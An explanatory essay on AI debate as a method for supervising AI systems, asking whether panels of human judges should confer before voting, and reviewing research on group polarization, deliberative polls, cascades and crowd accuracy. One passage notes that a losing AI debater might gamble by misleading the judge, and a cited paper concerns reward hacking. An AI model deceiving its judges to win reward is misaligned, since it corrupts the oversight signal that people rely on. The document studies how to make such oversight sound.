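# Group polarization and deliberative moderation when judges of AI debates confer before voting

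## How a panel judges an AI debate, and what polarization and moderation mean

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily judge unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and the developer trains the systems on that decision. The usual version has one judge. Some questions, however, depend on values that informed people weigh differently, so they have no answer key. For these contested-value questions, a developer may prefer a panel of several judges who read the same debate and whose votes combine into one verdict. Using a panel requires deciding whether the judges talk to one another before they vote.

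Two lines of research on group discussion are relevant to how to run a panel. One finds that discussion pushes a group further toward the side it already favoured. The other, which studies well-organized discussion among random samples of citizens, finds that groups end up slightly more moderate and better informed.

### From debate to training signal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method at OpenAI. They wanted a way to train systems on tasks where a person can neither produce a good answer nor tell whether a finished answer is good. The simplest version runs as follows:

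1. Two debaters, both AI systems, receive a question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each learns to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, for instance "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In one example from the proposal, someone asks where to go on vacation, and one debater answers Alaska, the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to think of the passport problem, because the debater who stood to gain from it raised it. The method depends on the claim that, in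 such games, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Training works by self-play, in which copies of one model debate each other many times. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the model so that winning statements become more likely. The algorithm uses a number for how well each debater did, called the training signal, which comes from the verdict.

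*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) computes each debater's score as a share of the judge's votes. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model supplies the scores.) The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution in one role and criticized it in the other, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solver won. The team sampled the judge eight times independently for each exchange. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

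If the judge only picked a winner, the scores would instead be 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a debater who is behind would then have nothing to lose by gambling, and misleading the judge can be such a gamble. They suggested letting the judge give one debater any score between −1 and 1, and the opponent the negative of that score. This is more demanding for the judge, who has to decide how much better one side was.

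To save human time, the 2018 proposal also has a second model learn to predict human verdicts and judge most debates in people's place. If discussion among the judges shifts a panel's verdicts in one direction, the model would learn that shift and apply it to debates that no panel hears.

### Why one judge is not enough

Two AI debaters might argue over whether the law should allow a living adult to sell a kidney. One argues that it should, because payment would bring more donors forward and adults may decide about their own bodies. The other argues that it should not, because the sellers would mostly be poor, and an offer that only the poor accept is not much of a free choice. A good debate could settle some of the factual questions, such as how many more patients would receive a transplant or how sellers fare afterwards. But even if the judges agreed on all the facts, one might still put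 liberty first and another the protection of the poor, and no expert could show that either was wrong.

Irving and colleagues analyse AI debate by replacing the human judge with a function H, which takes the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if the first debater wins and 0 if the second does. In a debate of two statements, the first debater wins under best play if some statement x makes H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible reply y. Longer debates let a judge of modest ability settle far harder problems. With enough statements, these include every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

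All of this takes H as given. On the kidney question, each way of weighing liberty against protection gives a different H, so the same two perfect debaters could produce a win for yes before one judge and for no before another. Whoever picks the judge then largely picks the answer, and training teaches the debaters to argue for that judge's values.

The 2018 proposal mentions a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, but as a remedy for a different weakness, belief bias, which is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses the human side at greater length. It argues that debate extends the reach of a strong judge and magnifies the biases of a weak one, so developers need to know how good people are at judging. It calls for experiments in which people stand in for the AI debaters,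 starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. It also proposes testing whether teams judge better than individuals, either by majority vote or by "several people talking through an answer together".

They also expected some disagreements about good and bad actions to survive any amount of knowledge and reflection. When a question depends on such a disagreement, they would have an AI system choose an action that is reasonable whichever side one takes, or return the question to people for more deliberation. Developers still have an interest in training on such questions. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks that they think most need methods like debate. Their own eight votes would not address these disagreements, though, because sampling one AI judge eight times reduces the noise in its verdicts without adding other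 people's values.

Instead of using a panel, the developer could draw a different person at random to judge each debate. When the reward equals the vote share, this gives the same average reward as a panel whose members vote separately, but with more noise. For example, if 60 percent of the population favours yes, then yes wins 60 percent of the time with single judges and receives an average vote share of 0.6 from a panel.

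Under majority rule, a panel's verdicts differ from those of a series of single judges. A panel of five drawn from that same population picks yes about 68 percent of the time, and a larger panel does so more often. Panel members can also confer before voting, which judges deciding alone cannot do.

### Three ways to take the vote

When judges vote separately, each reads the transcript alone and votes privately, without discussing it with the others. The developer combines the results by taking the majority, each side's share of the votes or the average rating, and may give more weight to judges who report more confidence.

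Judges who confer read the same transcript and discuss it before the final vote. They may then vote privately, which leaves each judge free to dissent, or follow a consensus rule, under which they must agree on one answer before reporting it. Because the rule requires agreement, unanimity under it is weak evidence that the judges were persuaded.

In the two-ballot procedure, the judges vote privately, confer, and vote privately again, and the developer keeps both sets of votes. The judges cast their first votes separately, before any discussion, so the developer can see what verdict the panel would have returned without conferring and compare it with the later one.

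Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) noted that existing debate experiments relied on a single judge, and tried several of these arrangements in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their judges answered privately before the debate and again after reading it. A collective stage followed, with three variants: a vote without discussion, a discussion with no duty to agree, and a discussion that had to end in consensus. Human groups of two to four judges talked for three to ten minutes, and a neutral coordinator opened the session and encouraged people to take part. Only AI judges worked under the consensus rule.

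The human judges answered again after talking, so the design is structured like a two-ballot procedure. However, Carro and colleagues used the successive answers to measure change and did not propose reporting two verdicts. Their questions were about science and technology and had correct answers, so they could score each procedure for accuracy.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also wants researchers to find out whether judges should talk. The agenda in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* includes the question of whether AI systems are better aligned when raters can discuss their preferences before assigning a rating. The item before it on the list is the idea of pooling many people's ratings and weighting them by confidence, which is a form of separate voting.

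The agenda assumes that every output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if the raters cannot see it immediately. This assumption fits computer code, which works or does not, but it is much harder to apply to kidney sales, where informed raters may continue to disagree about what would count as a good answer.

Conferring also takes more of the judges' time than voting separately and, unlike separate votes, has to be scheduled. The judges must all be free at once, and they can't judge other debates while they talk. This could matter at scale, since Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions.

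### Measuring what talk does to a panel

To say how far a discussion has moved a panel, put each judge's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On the kidney question, 0 means firmly against legal sale, 1 means firmly in favour, and 0.5 is neutral. Let m₁ and m₂ stand for the panel's average opinion before and after conferring. Let s₁ and s₂ stand for the standard deviation before and after, the usual measure of how widely opinions spread around their average. Then:

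- Homogenization = s₁ − s₂
- Polarization = S × (m₂ − m₁), where S is +1 if m₁ lies above 0.5 and −1 if it lies below

Homogenization is positive when opinions move closer together and negative when they spread apart. The standard deviation on this scale is at most 0.5, which occurs when half the panel is at 0 and half is at 1, so homogenization ranges from −0.5 to +0.5.

Polarization is positive when the average moves toward the extreme it was already nearer to. A panel that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has a polarization of +0.1. Moderation means a negative score, such as the −0.1 for a panel that goes from 0.6 to 0.5. The factor S makes the measure work on both sides of the midpoint, so a panel that opposes kidney sales at 0.4 and moves to 0.3 has also polarized by 0.1. The measure does not apply to a panel that starts at exactly 0.5, because it leans to neither side.

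A panel that moves from 0.6 to 0.2 counts as having moderated by 0.4, even though it ends further from neutral than it began. The measure tracks movement relative to the panel's starting side, not how extreme the final position is.

The average and the spread can move independently. Suppose five judges start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Here are four invented outcomes of their discussion:

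| Ratings after conferring | Average | Standard deviation | Polarization | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.17 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.33 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.26 |

In the top row, the opponents of legal sale became less opposed, and one changed sides. In the row below it, the opponents kept their ratings while the supporters became more strongly in favor, which produced the same polarization but a wider spread. The bottom row shows complete agreement and no polarization. If each judge votes yes with a rating above 0.5, yes wins in every row, so a developer who recorded only the winner would miss these differences.

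Critics of group discussion also worry about domination, in which the group's average shifts toward the opinion of its socially advantaged members, such as the richer or better educated. Domination is calculated like polarization, except that the sign is positive when the average moves toward the advantaged members' initial opinion. If the better-off judges on the kidney panel begin more favourable to legal sale than the panel as a whole, a rise in the panel's average from 0.6 to 0.7 is both polarization and domination.

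### Group polarization and the distance between camps

In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) uses "polarization" in the sense just defined. He writes that deliberation tends to move a group toward a more extreme point in the direction its members already favoured. People who oppose the minimum wage, for instance, are likely to oppose it more after talking to each other. In writing about party politics, the word usually refers to the distance between political camps, such as the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. Either quantity can rise while the other falls.

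Suppose three judges on the kidney panel are at 0.8 and two are at 0.3. The panel's average is 0.6, and the camps are 0.5 apart. If discussion moves the two at 0.3 up to 0.55, the average rises to 0.7. The group has polarized by 0.1, even though the distance between the camps has halved to 0.25. If discussion instead moves those two down to 0.05, the average falls to 0.5. The group has moderated by 0.1, but the distance between the camps has grown to 0.75.

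The two kinds of polarization are easy to confuse because they rise together when members of each camp talk only to each other. Sunstein is concerned with this case in *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, where like-minded people who discuss an issue online end up with a more extreme version of the view they already held. Suppose the three supporters talk in one room and the two opponents in another, and the supporters move from 0.8 to 0.9 while the opponents move from 0.3 to 0.2. Each group has polarized by 0.1, and the gap between them has widened from 0.5 to 0.7.

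A group with mixed views can instead become less polarized. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll. This is James Fishkin's method of surveying a random sample of citizens before and after organized discussion. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five major issues, and their policy attitudes showed what the researchers call "large, depolarizing changes". According to Stanford University (2021), Democrats and Republicans began extremely far apart on 26 of the proposals and moved closer on 22 of them, significantly so on 19.

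Those figures measure the distance between parties. They don't show whether any one discussion group moved toward or away from the extreme nearer to its own starting average, which is what Sunstein's law is about. As they stand, the two results neither confirm nor refute each other. Fishkin and colleagues remark that the literatures on partisan polarization and on democratic deliberation "have not had much connection with one another". When two authors both use the word "polarization", it is easy to miss that they are measuring different things.

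For a panel of judges, the group's average matters more than the distance between camps. When the verdict is an average rating, polarization is the change in the verdict, so it directly affects the training signal. The distance between camps can shrink a lot without changing that rating, for example when two camps of equal size move toward each other by the same amount.

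## Against conferring because groups move to extremes

The main argument for keeping judges apart is Sunstein's law of group polarization, which implies that a panel that confers will return a stronger version of the verdict it would have returned anyway. In *Deliberative Trouble?*, Sunstein (2000) asks whether there is then any reason to think that deliberation improves anything. Suppose two panels read the same debate on kidney sales, one leaning slightly for legal sale and the other slightly against. By Sunstein's law, conferring leaves them further apart, even though the panels differ only in who sat on them.

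In Sunstein's account, group members can be rational and still polarize. Someone who hears mostly good arguments for one side and moves toward it is responding sensibly, but the arguments people hear depend on who else is in the group. "Extreme" here only means nearer to the end of the experimenter's scale, so the members need not be extremists.

The law covers both joint decisions and private opinions. When a group must return a joint decision, that decision tends to be more extreme than the members' median opinion before discussion, which some psychologists call a choice shift. Members who answer anonymously after the discussion also tend to have become more extreme. The two effects usually occur together, but a decision rule can produce a choice shift even if nobody's private opinion changes. If a panel has to be unanimous and its most extreme members are also its most stubborn, the others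 have to give way. A panel that votes privately after conferring avoids that pressure, though its members' opinions may still have become more extreme.

### From the risky shift to a general pattern

The research began with Stoner's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961). Stoner gave male graduate students of industrial management a series of choices involving risk. In one, they judged how likely it had to be that a company was financially sound before the risk was worth taking. The students answered alone, then discussed each case and agreed on an answer. Sunstein reports that twelve of the thirteen groups moved toward greater risk, and that the members' private opinions moved the same way.

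Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, asked whether groups would take fewer risks than individuals, take more, or average their members' views. All three outcomes had seemed equally likely. They used twelve everyday situations in which a person chooses between a safe course and a riskier one with a better reward. Several teams soon reproduced Stoner's "risky shift" in groups of men and in groups of women.

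The name did not last, because groups reliably became more cautious when they discussed certain problems, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. In Stoner's own data, the largest shifts toward risk came on problems where members had already leaned strongly toward risk, and members hardly shifted on problems where they had started near the middle of the scale. Discussion seemed to strengthen whatever leaning the group began with.

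Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni tested this on political attitudes in 1969, with 140 male secondary-school students. The students rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, discussed them in small groups until they agreed on a rating, and then rated them again individually. They began mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans. Both opinions grew stronger during the discussions, and the students kept the stronger opinions when they rated the statements individually afterwards.

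*Group-Induced Extremization* (Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, 1973) covers this and nine other published studies. The averages below come from that review, converted to the 0-to-1 scale used for the kidney panel. Willem Doise had students rate their own school, David Myers and George Bishop formed groups of more and less prejudiced people to discuss race relations, and Colin Fraser and colleagues used dilemmas like Stoner's.

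| Study | Subject of discussion | Before | After | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni | De Gaulle | 0.65 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni | Americans | 0.40 | 0.32 | +0.08 |
| Doise | Members' own school | 0.44 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| Myers and Bishop | Race relations, more prejudiced groups | 0.44 | 0.33 | +0.11 |
| Myers and Bishop | Race relations, less prejudiced groups | 0.66 | 0.69 | +0.03 |
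| Fraser and colleagues | Dilemmas on which people leaned toward risk | 0.24 | 0.11 | +0.13 |
| Fraser and colleagues | Dilemmas on which people leaned toward caution | 0.71 | 0.74 | +0.03 |

Every shift in the table is outward, though the one toward caution was too small to be statistically significant. Most are modest, and a typical one would move a kidney panel from 0.60 to about 0.66. Each figure is an average over all the groups in a study, so it may understate the shifts within groups. A group that leaned against the general trend and moved further in that direction would reduce the average shift. Repeating the questions without discussion produced no shift, so the movement was not just an effect of answering twice.

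By 1986 there were enough experiments for Daniel Isenberg to combine their results statistically. Sunstein adopts Isenberg's definition of group polarization, in which an initial tendency of individual members is "enhanced following group discussion".

### Who does the moving

A group's average can become more extreme even if none of its members does. Lamm and colleagues show this with four people on a scale from −5 to +5. The four start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, for an average of 1.5. During the discussion, the lone dissenter moves from −2 to 0 and the other three stay where they were. The average rises to 2.0, a polarization of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is as large as the de Gaulle result. But the members' average distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2.0.

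When most of a group starts on one side, the minority hears more arguments against its view than for it and may also feel pressure to conform. If the minority moves toward the majority, the group's average becomes more extreme. Lamm and colleagues think that much of the published polarization effect arose this way. In a 1966 experiment, Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach found no increase in the extremity of individual opinions, but a later analysis of the same data showed that the group averages had become more extreme.

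In a 1971 experiment that did not require groups to reach consensus, Myers and Bishop did find that individuals became more extreme, but they used only questions on which people already leaned clearly to one side. Lamm and colleagues took the result as evidence that majority members sometimes become more extreme too, and asked for a replication. They also concluded that it would be misleading to speak of a general shift to extremes, since the effect appeared only where most members started on the same side.

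When a panel reports an average rating, its verdict can shift in favor of kidney sales because supporters have talked one another into a stronger view or because one opponent has softened. The first case looks like the self-reinforcement that worries Sunstein. In the second, the opponent may have heard a good argument or may have got tired of disagreeing, and we can't tell which from the average.

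### Why discussion moves the average

The explanation with the most direct support is based on the arguments people hear. A person's opinion depends partly on the considerations they have in mind, and discussion adds other people's. In a group that leans one way, most of the added considerations favour that side.

Suppose five judges each know five arguments about legalising kidney sales, three for and two against, and each judge's rating is the share of known arguments that favour legal sale. All five start at 0.6. They all know the same two arguments against, but the arguments in favour differ from judge to judge, and together they know nine of them. After the judges pool what they know, each knows all eleven arguments, nine of which favour legal sale, so every rating rises to 0.82.

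The result depends on which arguments the judges did not already share. If all five had known the same three arguments in favor of sale, and between them had known seven different arguments against it, pooling would have taken them from 0.6 to 0.3. The theory therefore explains why a group can move away from its starting lean, and why groups barely move on familiar public controversies, where everyone has heard most of the arguments.

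On average, 76 percent of the arguments in Myers and Bishop's 1971 discussions favoured the side that was already dominant. Across 84 discussions, polarization was greater when the arguments were more one-sided. Lamm and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises partly because members who win approval for a popular argument are encouraged to offer another.

This mechanism should be weaker after an AI debate than in most of these experiments. The judges have all read a case for each side, so each has less to tell the others that is new, although they still bring their own experience and sense of what matters.

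The rival explanation is social comparison. People want to see themselves, and to be seen, as holding the admirable position on an issue, but they don't know what that position is until they hear from the others. *On a danger of deliberative democracy* (Sunstein, 2002) gives the example of someone who thinks she favours gun control more than most people do, then joins a group that favours it strongly. Her old position now looks lukewarm, so she takes a stronger one. If several members do the same, the group's average position becomes more extreme without anyone having offered a reason.

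Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt separated the two explanations by letting people learn one another's positions without discussing them. This produced about half the shift that discussion did. Something other than argument therefore seems to cause part of the shift, but it need not be concern for one's image. As Sunstein points out, other people's positions are also information, and someone who learns that several others favour a risk may reasonably infer that they have reasons for it.

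Another test used groups split into two opposed camps. If people mainly compare themselves with their own side, each camp should become more extreme and the gap should grow. If they respond to arguments, each camp hears new ones from the other and the gap should shrink. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports that the gap shrank greatly in two experiments with 455 undergraduates. The group averages still polarized as usual, but by much less. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur concluded in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization.

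Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron disagreed, arguing in 1977 that comparing themselves with others gives people the motive to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. A later experiment on whether people would give up money for the sake of fairness supported social influence rather than persuasive arguments as the explanation. Isenberg's 1986 analysis found that both processes contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Social comparison matters more for contested values than for puzzles, because people want to see themselves as caring about the poor, or about liberty.

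Another theory is that people who identify with a group conform to their image of its typical member rather than to its average. The typical member differs little from the rest of the group and a lot from outsiders. Suppose four supporters of kidney sales stand at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and they place opponents at 0.3. The supporter at 0.8 has the highest ratio of distance from the opponents to average distance from the other supporters, and so seems the most typical, although the group's average is 0.75. If the members conform to that image, the average rises.

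Shared identity seems to strengthen polarization, and feeling that one has little in common with the others weakens it. Some of the effect may be limited to what people say in public. Doise found a stronger shift among students who had just been asked to guess what a rival school thought of them, but the difference disappeared in the individual ratings they gave after the group had agreed. In experiments where the rest of a group gave plainly wrong answers, people publicly agreed far more often when they saw the others as members of their own group, but this made little difference to their private answers. If that holds for panels, a final private ballot would remove part of the pressure to conform.

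Agreement may also make people more extreme by making them more confident. Sunstein suggests that people who are unsure of a view tend to state it cautiously, and that they become more confident and more extreme when they find that others agree. Baron and colleagues tested a version of this in 1996 by telling people that others shared their views, and found that this alone made their views more extreme. The same could happen on a panel as soon as the judges reveal which debater they favour, before anyone gives a reason.

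Speaking can itself contribute to polarization. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Members who repeatedly stated their own attitude became more extreme. When the researchers coded the discussions, they found a stronger effect in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments and used them as their own. Time limits and a moderator who discourages repetition might therefore reduce polarization, even if they leave the range of arguments unchanged.

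### Boulder and Colorado Springs

The experiment closest to Sunstein's worry about contested values took place in Colorado in 2005. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The participants met in small groups, only with people from their own city, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each person gave their opinions privately before the discussion and again after the group had tried to reach a decision.

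Discussion made the liberal groups more liberal on all three issues and the conservative groups more conservative. In an earlier working paper, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie also report that the spread of opinion narrowed within the groups and that the division between the two cities grew significantly wider. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers stress that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. The participants had therefore not merely gone along with a group decision in public.

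Discussion within like-minded camps can widen the overall spread of opinion even as it narrows the spread within each camp. With two camps of equal size, the overall variance is the average variance within the camps plus the square of half the gap between their averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Boulder starts at 0.65 and Colorado Springs at 0.40, each with a standard deviation of 0.20. Discussion moves them to 0.75 and 0.30 and cuts each standard deviation to 0.12. The overall standard deviation rises from about 0.236 to 0.255, even though opinions within each camp are now closer together. The overall average stays at 0.525, so a developer who sorted judges into like-minded panels and looked only at that average would conclude that conferring had changed nothing.

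The experiment is strong evidence about like-minded groups discussing questions of value. It had no mixed groups for comparison and no balanced briefing, and the groups were asked to try to agree. In a later book, Sunstein (2009) warns mainly about groups like these, whose members can discredit outsiders' views because no outsider is present to object.

### Judges who sit with their own side

Professional judges also confer before voting. In the US federal courts of appeals, three judges normally read briefs from both sides, hear argument, discuss the case and vote. Because the courts mostly assign judges to cases without regard to party, some panels consist entirely of judges appointed by presidents of one party. In 2000 Sunstein argued that group polarization might be a reason to make these single-party panels less common.

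He later examined thousands of these judges' votes with David Schkade and others. In many areas of law, Republican appointees voted more conservatively when both colleagues were also Republican appointees, and Democratic appointees voted more liberally when both colleagues were Democratic appointees. Judges who sat with two appointees of the other party voted more like them. On abortion and the death penalty, however, the makeup of the panel made little difference to how each judge voted, though Republican and Democratic appointees still voted differently from each other.

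These panels resemble panels for AI debates more than the laboratory groups do, because the judges have a strong written case from each side before they talk. Amplification still occurred on single-party panels, which suggests that a balanced transcript would not be enough to prevent it. The exceptions suggest that judges with firm convictions resist their colleagues' influence, which fits Sunstein's observation that views based on much thought are the least likely to shift. An AI debate on abortion might therefore polarize a panel less than a debate on kidney sales, which fewer people have thought about.

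Court votes are still an indirect measure of what conferring does. Judges don't record a private vote before they discuss a case, so researchers compare different kinds of panels instead of comparing each panel's views before and after discussion. A judge may also join a majority opinion to avoid the work of writing a dissent.

### What Sunstein conceded

As early as his 1999 draft, Sunstein noted in a footnote that the groups in James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls "do not polarize, at least not systematically". *Deliberative Trouble?* discusses this exception to the law of group polarization at length. Some results look like polarization. In one poll, for example, support for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70 to 85 percent. In other cases, opinion moved against the initial majority, as when the share who wanted divorce to be harder to get rose from 36 to 57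 percent.

He gives four reasons why these groups might behave differently:

- They did not vote as a group, so nobody had to sign up to a joint decision.
- A moderator oversaw the discussion and tried to keep it open.
- The members were highly diverse, so like-minded people could not talk only among themselves.
- Written materials set out detailed arguments for both sides, which widened the pool of arguments beyond what the members brought with them.

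These reasons are plausible, but the polls varied all four conditions at once, so they cannot show how much each one matters. Diversity alone may not be enough, because Sunstein notes that mock juries drawn from the general public also shifted. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) found this shift when jurors set damage awards.

The older experiments left the same four conditions untested. Most of the groups in the 1973 review had to agree on an answer, and the discussions relied on whatever arguments members brought with them. When researchers measured individual opinions after the group had agreed, the shift usually remained, so the requirement to agree cannot explain all of it. But no experiment of that kind shows what happens when a mixed group starts from a balanced briefing and a moderator leads the discussion. Sunstein concluded that seemingly small changes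 in the arrangements could increase, reduce or possibly eliminate polarization.

A panel judging an AI debate falls somewhere between the two kinds of group. The debate supplies a case for each side, which is the condition the laboratory groups most clearly lacked. The developer decides whether to have a moderator and whether to require agreement, but only partly controls the panel's diversity, which depends on the public the judges come from.

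### A panel drawn from a public that leans one way

Random selection produces mixed panels when the public is evenly divided, but many panels are close to like-minded when it is not. If 80 percent of the public favours legal kidney sales, a random panel of five has at most one opponent about 74 percent of the time and none about 33 percent of the time. Most of these panels therefore have the lopsided majority that laboratory studies associate with polarization, even though nobody sorted the judges by opinion.

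The law also predicts which way the verdicts would move over many debates. Assume that each panel's average rating leans the same way as its majority, and that conferring polarizes every panel by 0.06, about the middle of the range in the older experiments. With 80 percent of the public in favour, about 94 percent of panels start on the yes side and move up, and 6 percent start on the no side and move down. The average verdict rises by 0.06 × (0.94 − 0.06), or about 0.05. With 60 percent in favour, only 68 percent of panels lean yes, so most of the movement cancels and the average rises by about 0.02. In both cases the yes-leaning and no-leaning panels end up 0.12 further apart.

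If Sunstein's law holds for such panels, a training signal based on conferring judges would exaggerate the public's lean, especially where the public was already most one-sided. The AI debaters would then learn that arguments for the popular side earn more reward than the public's own opinions justify. Separate votes avoid this because their average over many panels equals the average opinion that members of the public would form after reading the debate on their own.

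## Against conferring because judges copy each other's mistakes

A second argument for separate votes does not depend on Sunstein's law. Several judges are more reliable than one because they make different mistakes. For example, one judge might overestimate how many more patients would get a kidney if sales were legal while another underestimates it, and the two errors would partly cancel in the average. If the judges talk first, one may adopt the other's mistake, and their errors would then no longer cancel.

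### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, which is 0 when one judge's error gives no clue to another's and 1 when all the judges make the same error. The sum of the errors has variance nv + n(n − 1)rv, where the first term comes from the judges taken singly and the second from all the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the error in the panel's average:

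v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For nine judges, the variance is v/9 when r = 0 and 5v/9 when r = 0.5, so the nine correlated judges are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Adding more judges at r = 0.5 barely helps, because the variance stays above v/2 however large the panel is.

Conferring can raise r, the correlation between judges' errors, without making the panel's average less accurate, because it can also lower v, the variance of each judge's error. If nine judges with independent errors all adopt the panel's initial average, r rises to 1 and the variance of each judge's error falls to v/9. The average stays the same, so it is exactly as accurate as before. Copying makes the average less accurate only when judges copy the wrong people, such as a confident colleague who is mistaken.

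### What students did with each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested a very mild form of copying. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, each student alone in a cubicle, and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and could not talk to the others. Students earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

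For two of the questions, students learned nothing about the others' answers. For another two, they saw the group's average from the previous round, and for the last two, they saw every member's answers from all previous rounds.

When students saw other people's answers, the spread of estimates fell sharply, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The estimates often converged on a wrong value, which left the truth nearer the edge of the group's range or outside it. Students who saw others' answers also became more confident than those who did not, although the group was no more accurate. This is a reason for developers to be cautious about weighting votes by confidence, which is one of the ideas on UK AISI's list.

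The paper's title is stronger than this result. The groups' collective answers did not get worse, and with the average on display they got slightly better. Individual students must also have improved, because of an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use themselves:

Collective error = average individual error − diversity

The three terms are squared distances: from the group's average to the truth (collective error), from each person's estimate to the truth (individual error), and from each estimate to the group's average (diversity). Suppose 50 percent of kidney sellers later regret the sale, and three judges guess 40, 60 and 80 percent. Their average is 60, so the collective error is 100, which equals an average individual error of 367 minus a diversity of 267. If all three settle on 60, diversity drops to 0 and individual error to 100, but the collective error stays at 100. The judges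 are more accurate on average, but a developer who uses only the panel's average gains nothing.

### Cascades and neglected knowledge

In an actual discussion, judges give their opinions one after another, and the order can matter a great deal. Suppose nine judges are deciding whether a debater's statistic is sound, and each judge's own impression is right 70 percent of the time. The first two say it is sound. The third has the opposite impression but, outnumbered two to one, sensibly agrees with them. Every later judge is in the same position, so their statements add no information. Economists call this a cascade. If the first two judges disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third relies on their own impression.

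Under these rules, nine judges reach a wrong majority about 16 percent of the time if they speak in turn and about 10 percent of the time if they vote separately. When they speak in turn, most of what they noticed goes unused, even though none of them is foolish or timid.

Frey and van de Rijt (2020) argue in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* that seeing other people's votes helps if everyone has already voted alone, and does harm if not. A panel that goes straight into discussion lacks the protection of an independent first vote.

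Groups rarely pool their members' private knowledge, although such pooling is the usual argument for letting judges confer. If one judge were a nurse who had looked after kidney donors, for example, the others could learn from her, but the discussion might never bring out what she knows. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested pooling in the 1980s with what they called hidden profiles. In a hidden profile, the facts that every member knows favour one option, while other facts, each known to only one member, together show that a different option is better. Groups have to combine these private facts to find the better option, and they rarely do. They spend most of their time on what everyone already knew.

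Part of the reason is probability. If each of nine judges has a 30 percent chance of raising any fact they know, a fact that all nine know comes up 96 percent of the time, and one that only the nurse knows comes up 30 percent of the time. Members may also be reluctant to raise something that nobody else can confirm. The neglect is worse when a group is trying to reach agreement than when it is looking for a correct answer, so a consensus rule would probably worsen it on a contested-value question.

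Hidden profiles are a weaker argument for separate votes than cascades are. They show that conferring often fails to deliver one of its main benefits, the pooling of private knowledge, but not that judges would do better without conferring. When judges vote separately, what a nurse on the panel knows influences only her own vote. The benefit of conferring may be smaller still after an AI debate, because the judges share the transcript and what remains to be pooled is mostly the private knowledge that groups neglect.

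### Groups that became more accurate

In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola challenged the idea that accuracy requires independence. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker 2018) reports the experiment, which had 1,360 participants. In groups of 40, participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. They then revised their answers twice, each time after seeing the average answer of their contacts in the group. In some groups everyone had the same number of contacts, while in others one randomly chosen person had many more than the rest.

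In groups where everyone had equal connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43 percent, much as in Zurich, but accuracy improved. The average person's error fell by 23 percent, and the error of the group's average fell by 10 percent. People who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's showed no significant improvement in their group's average.

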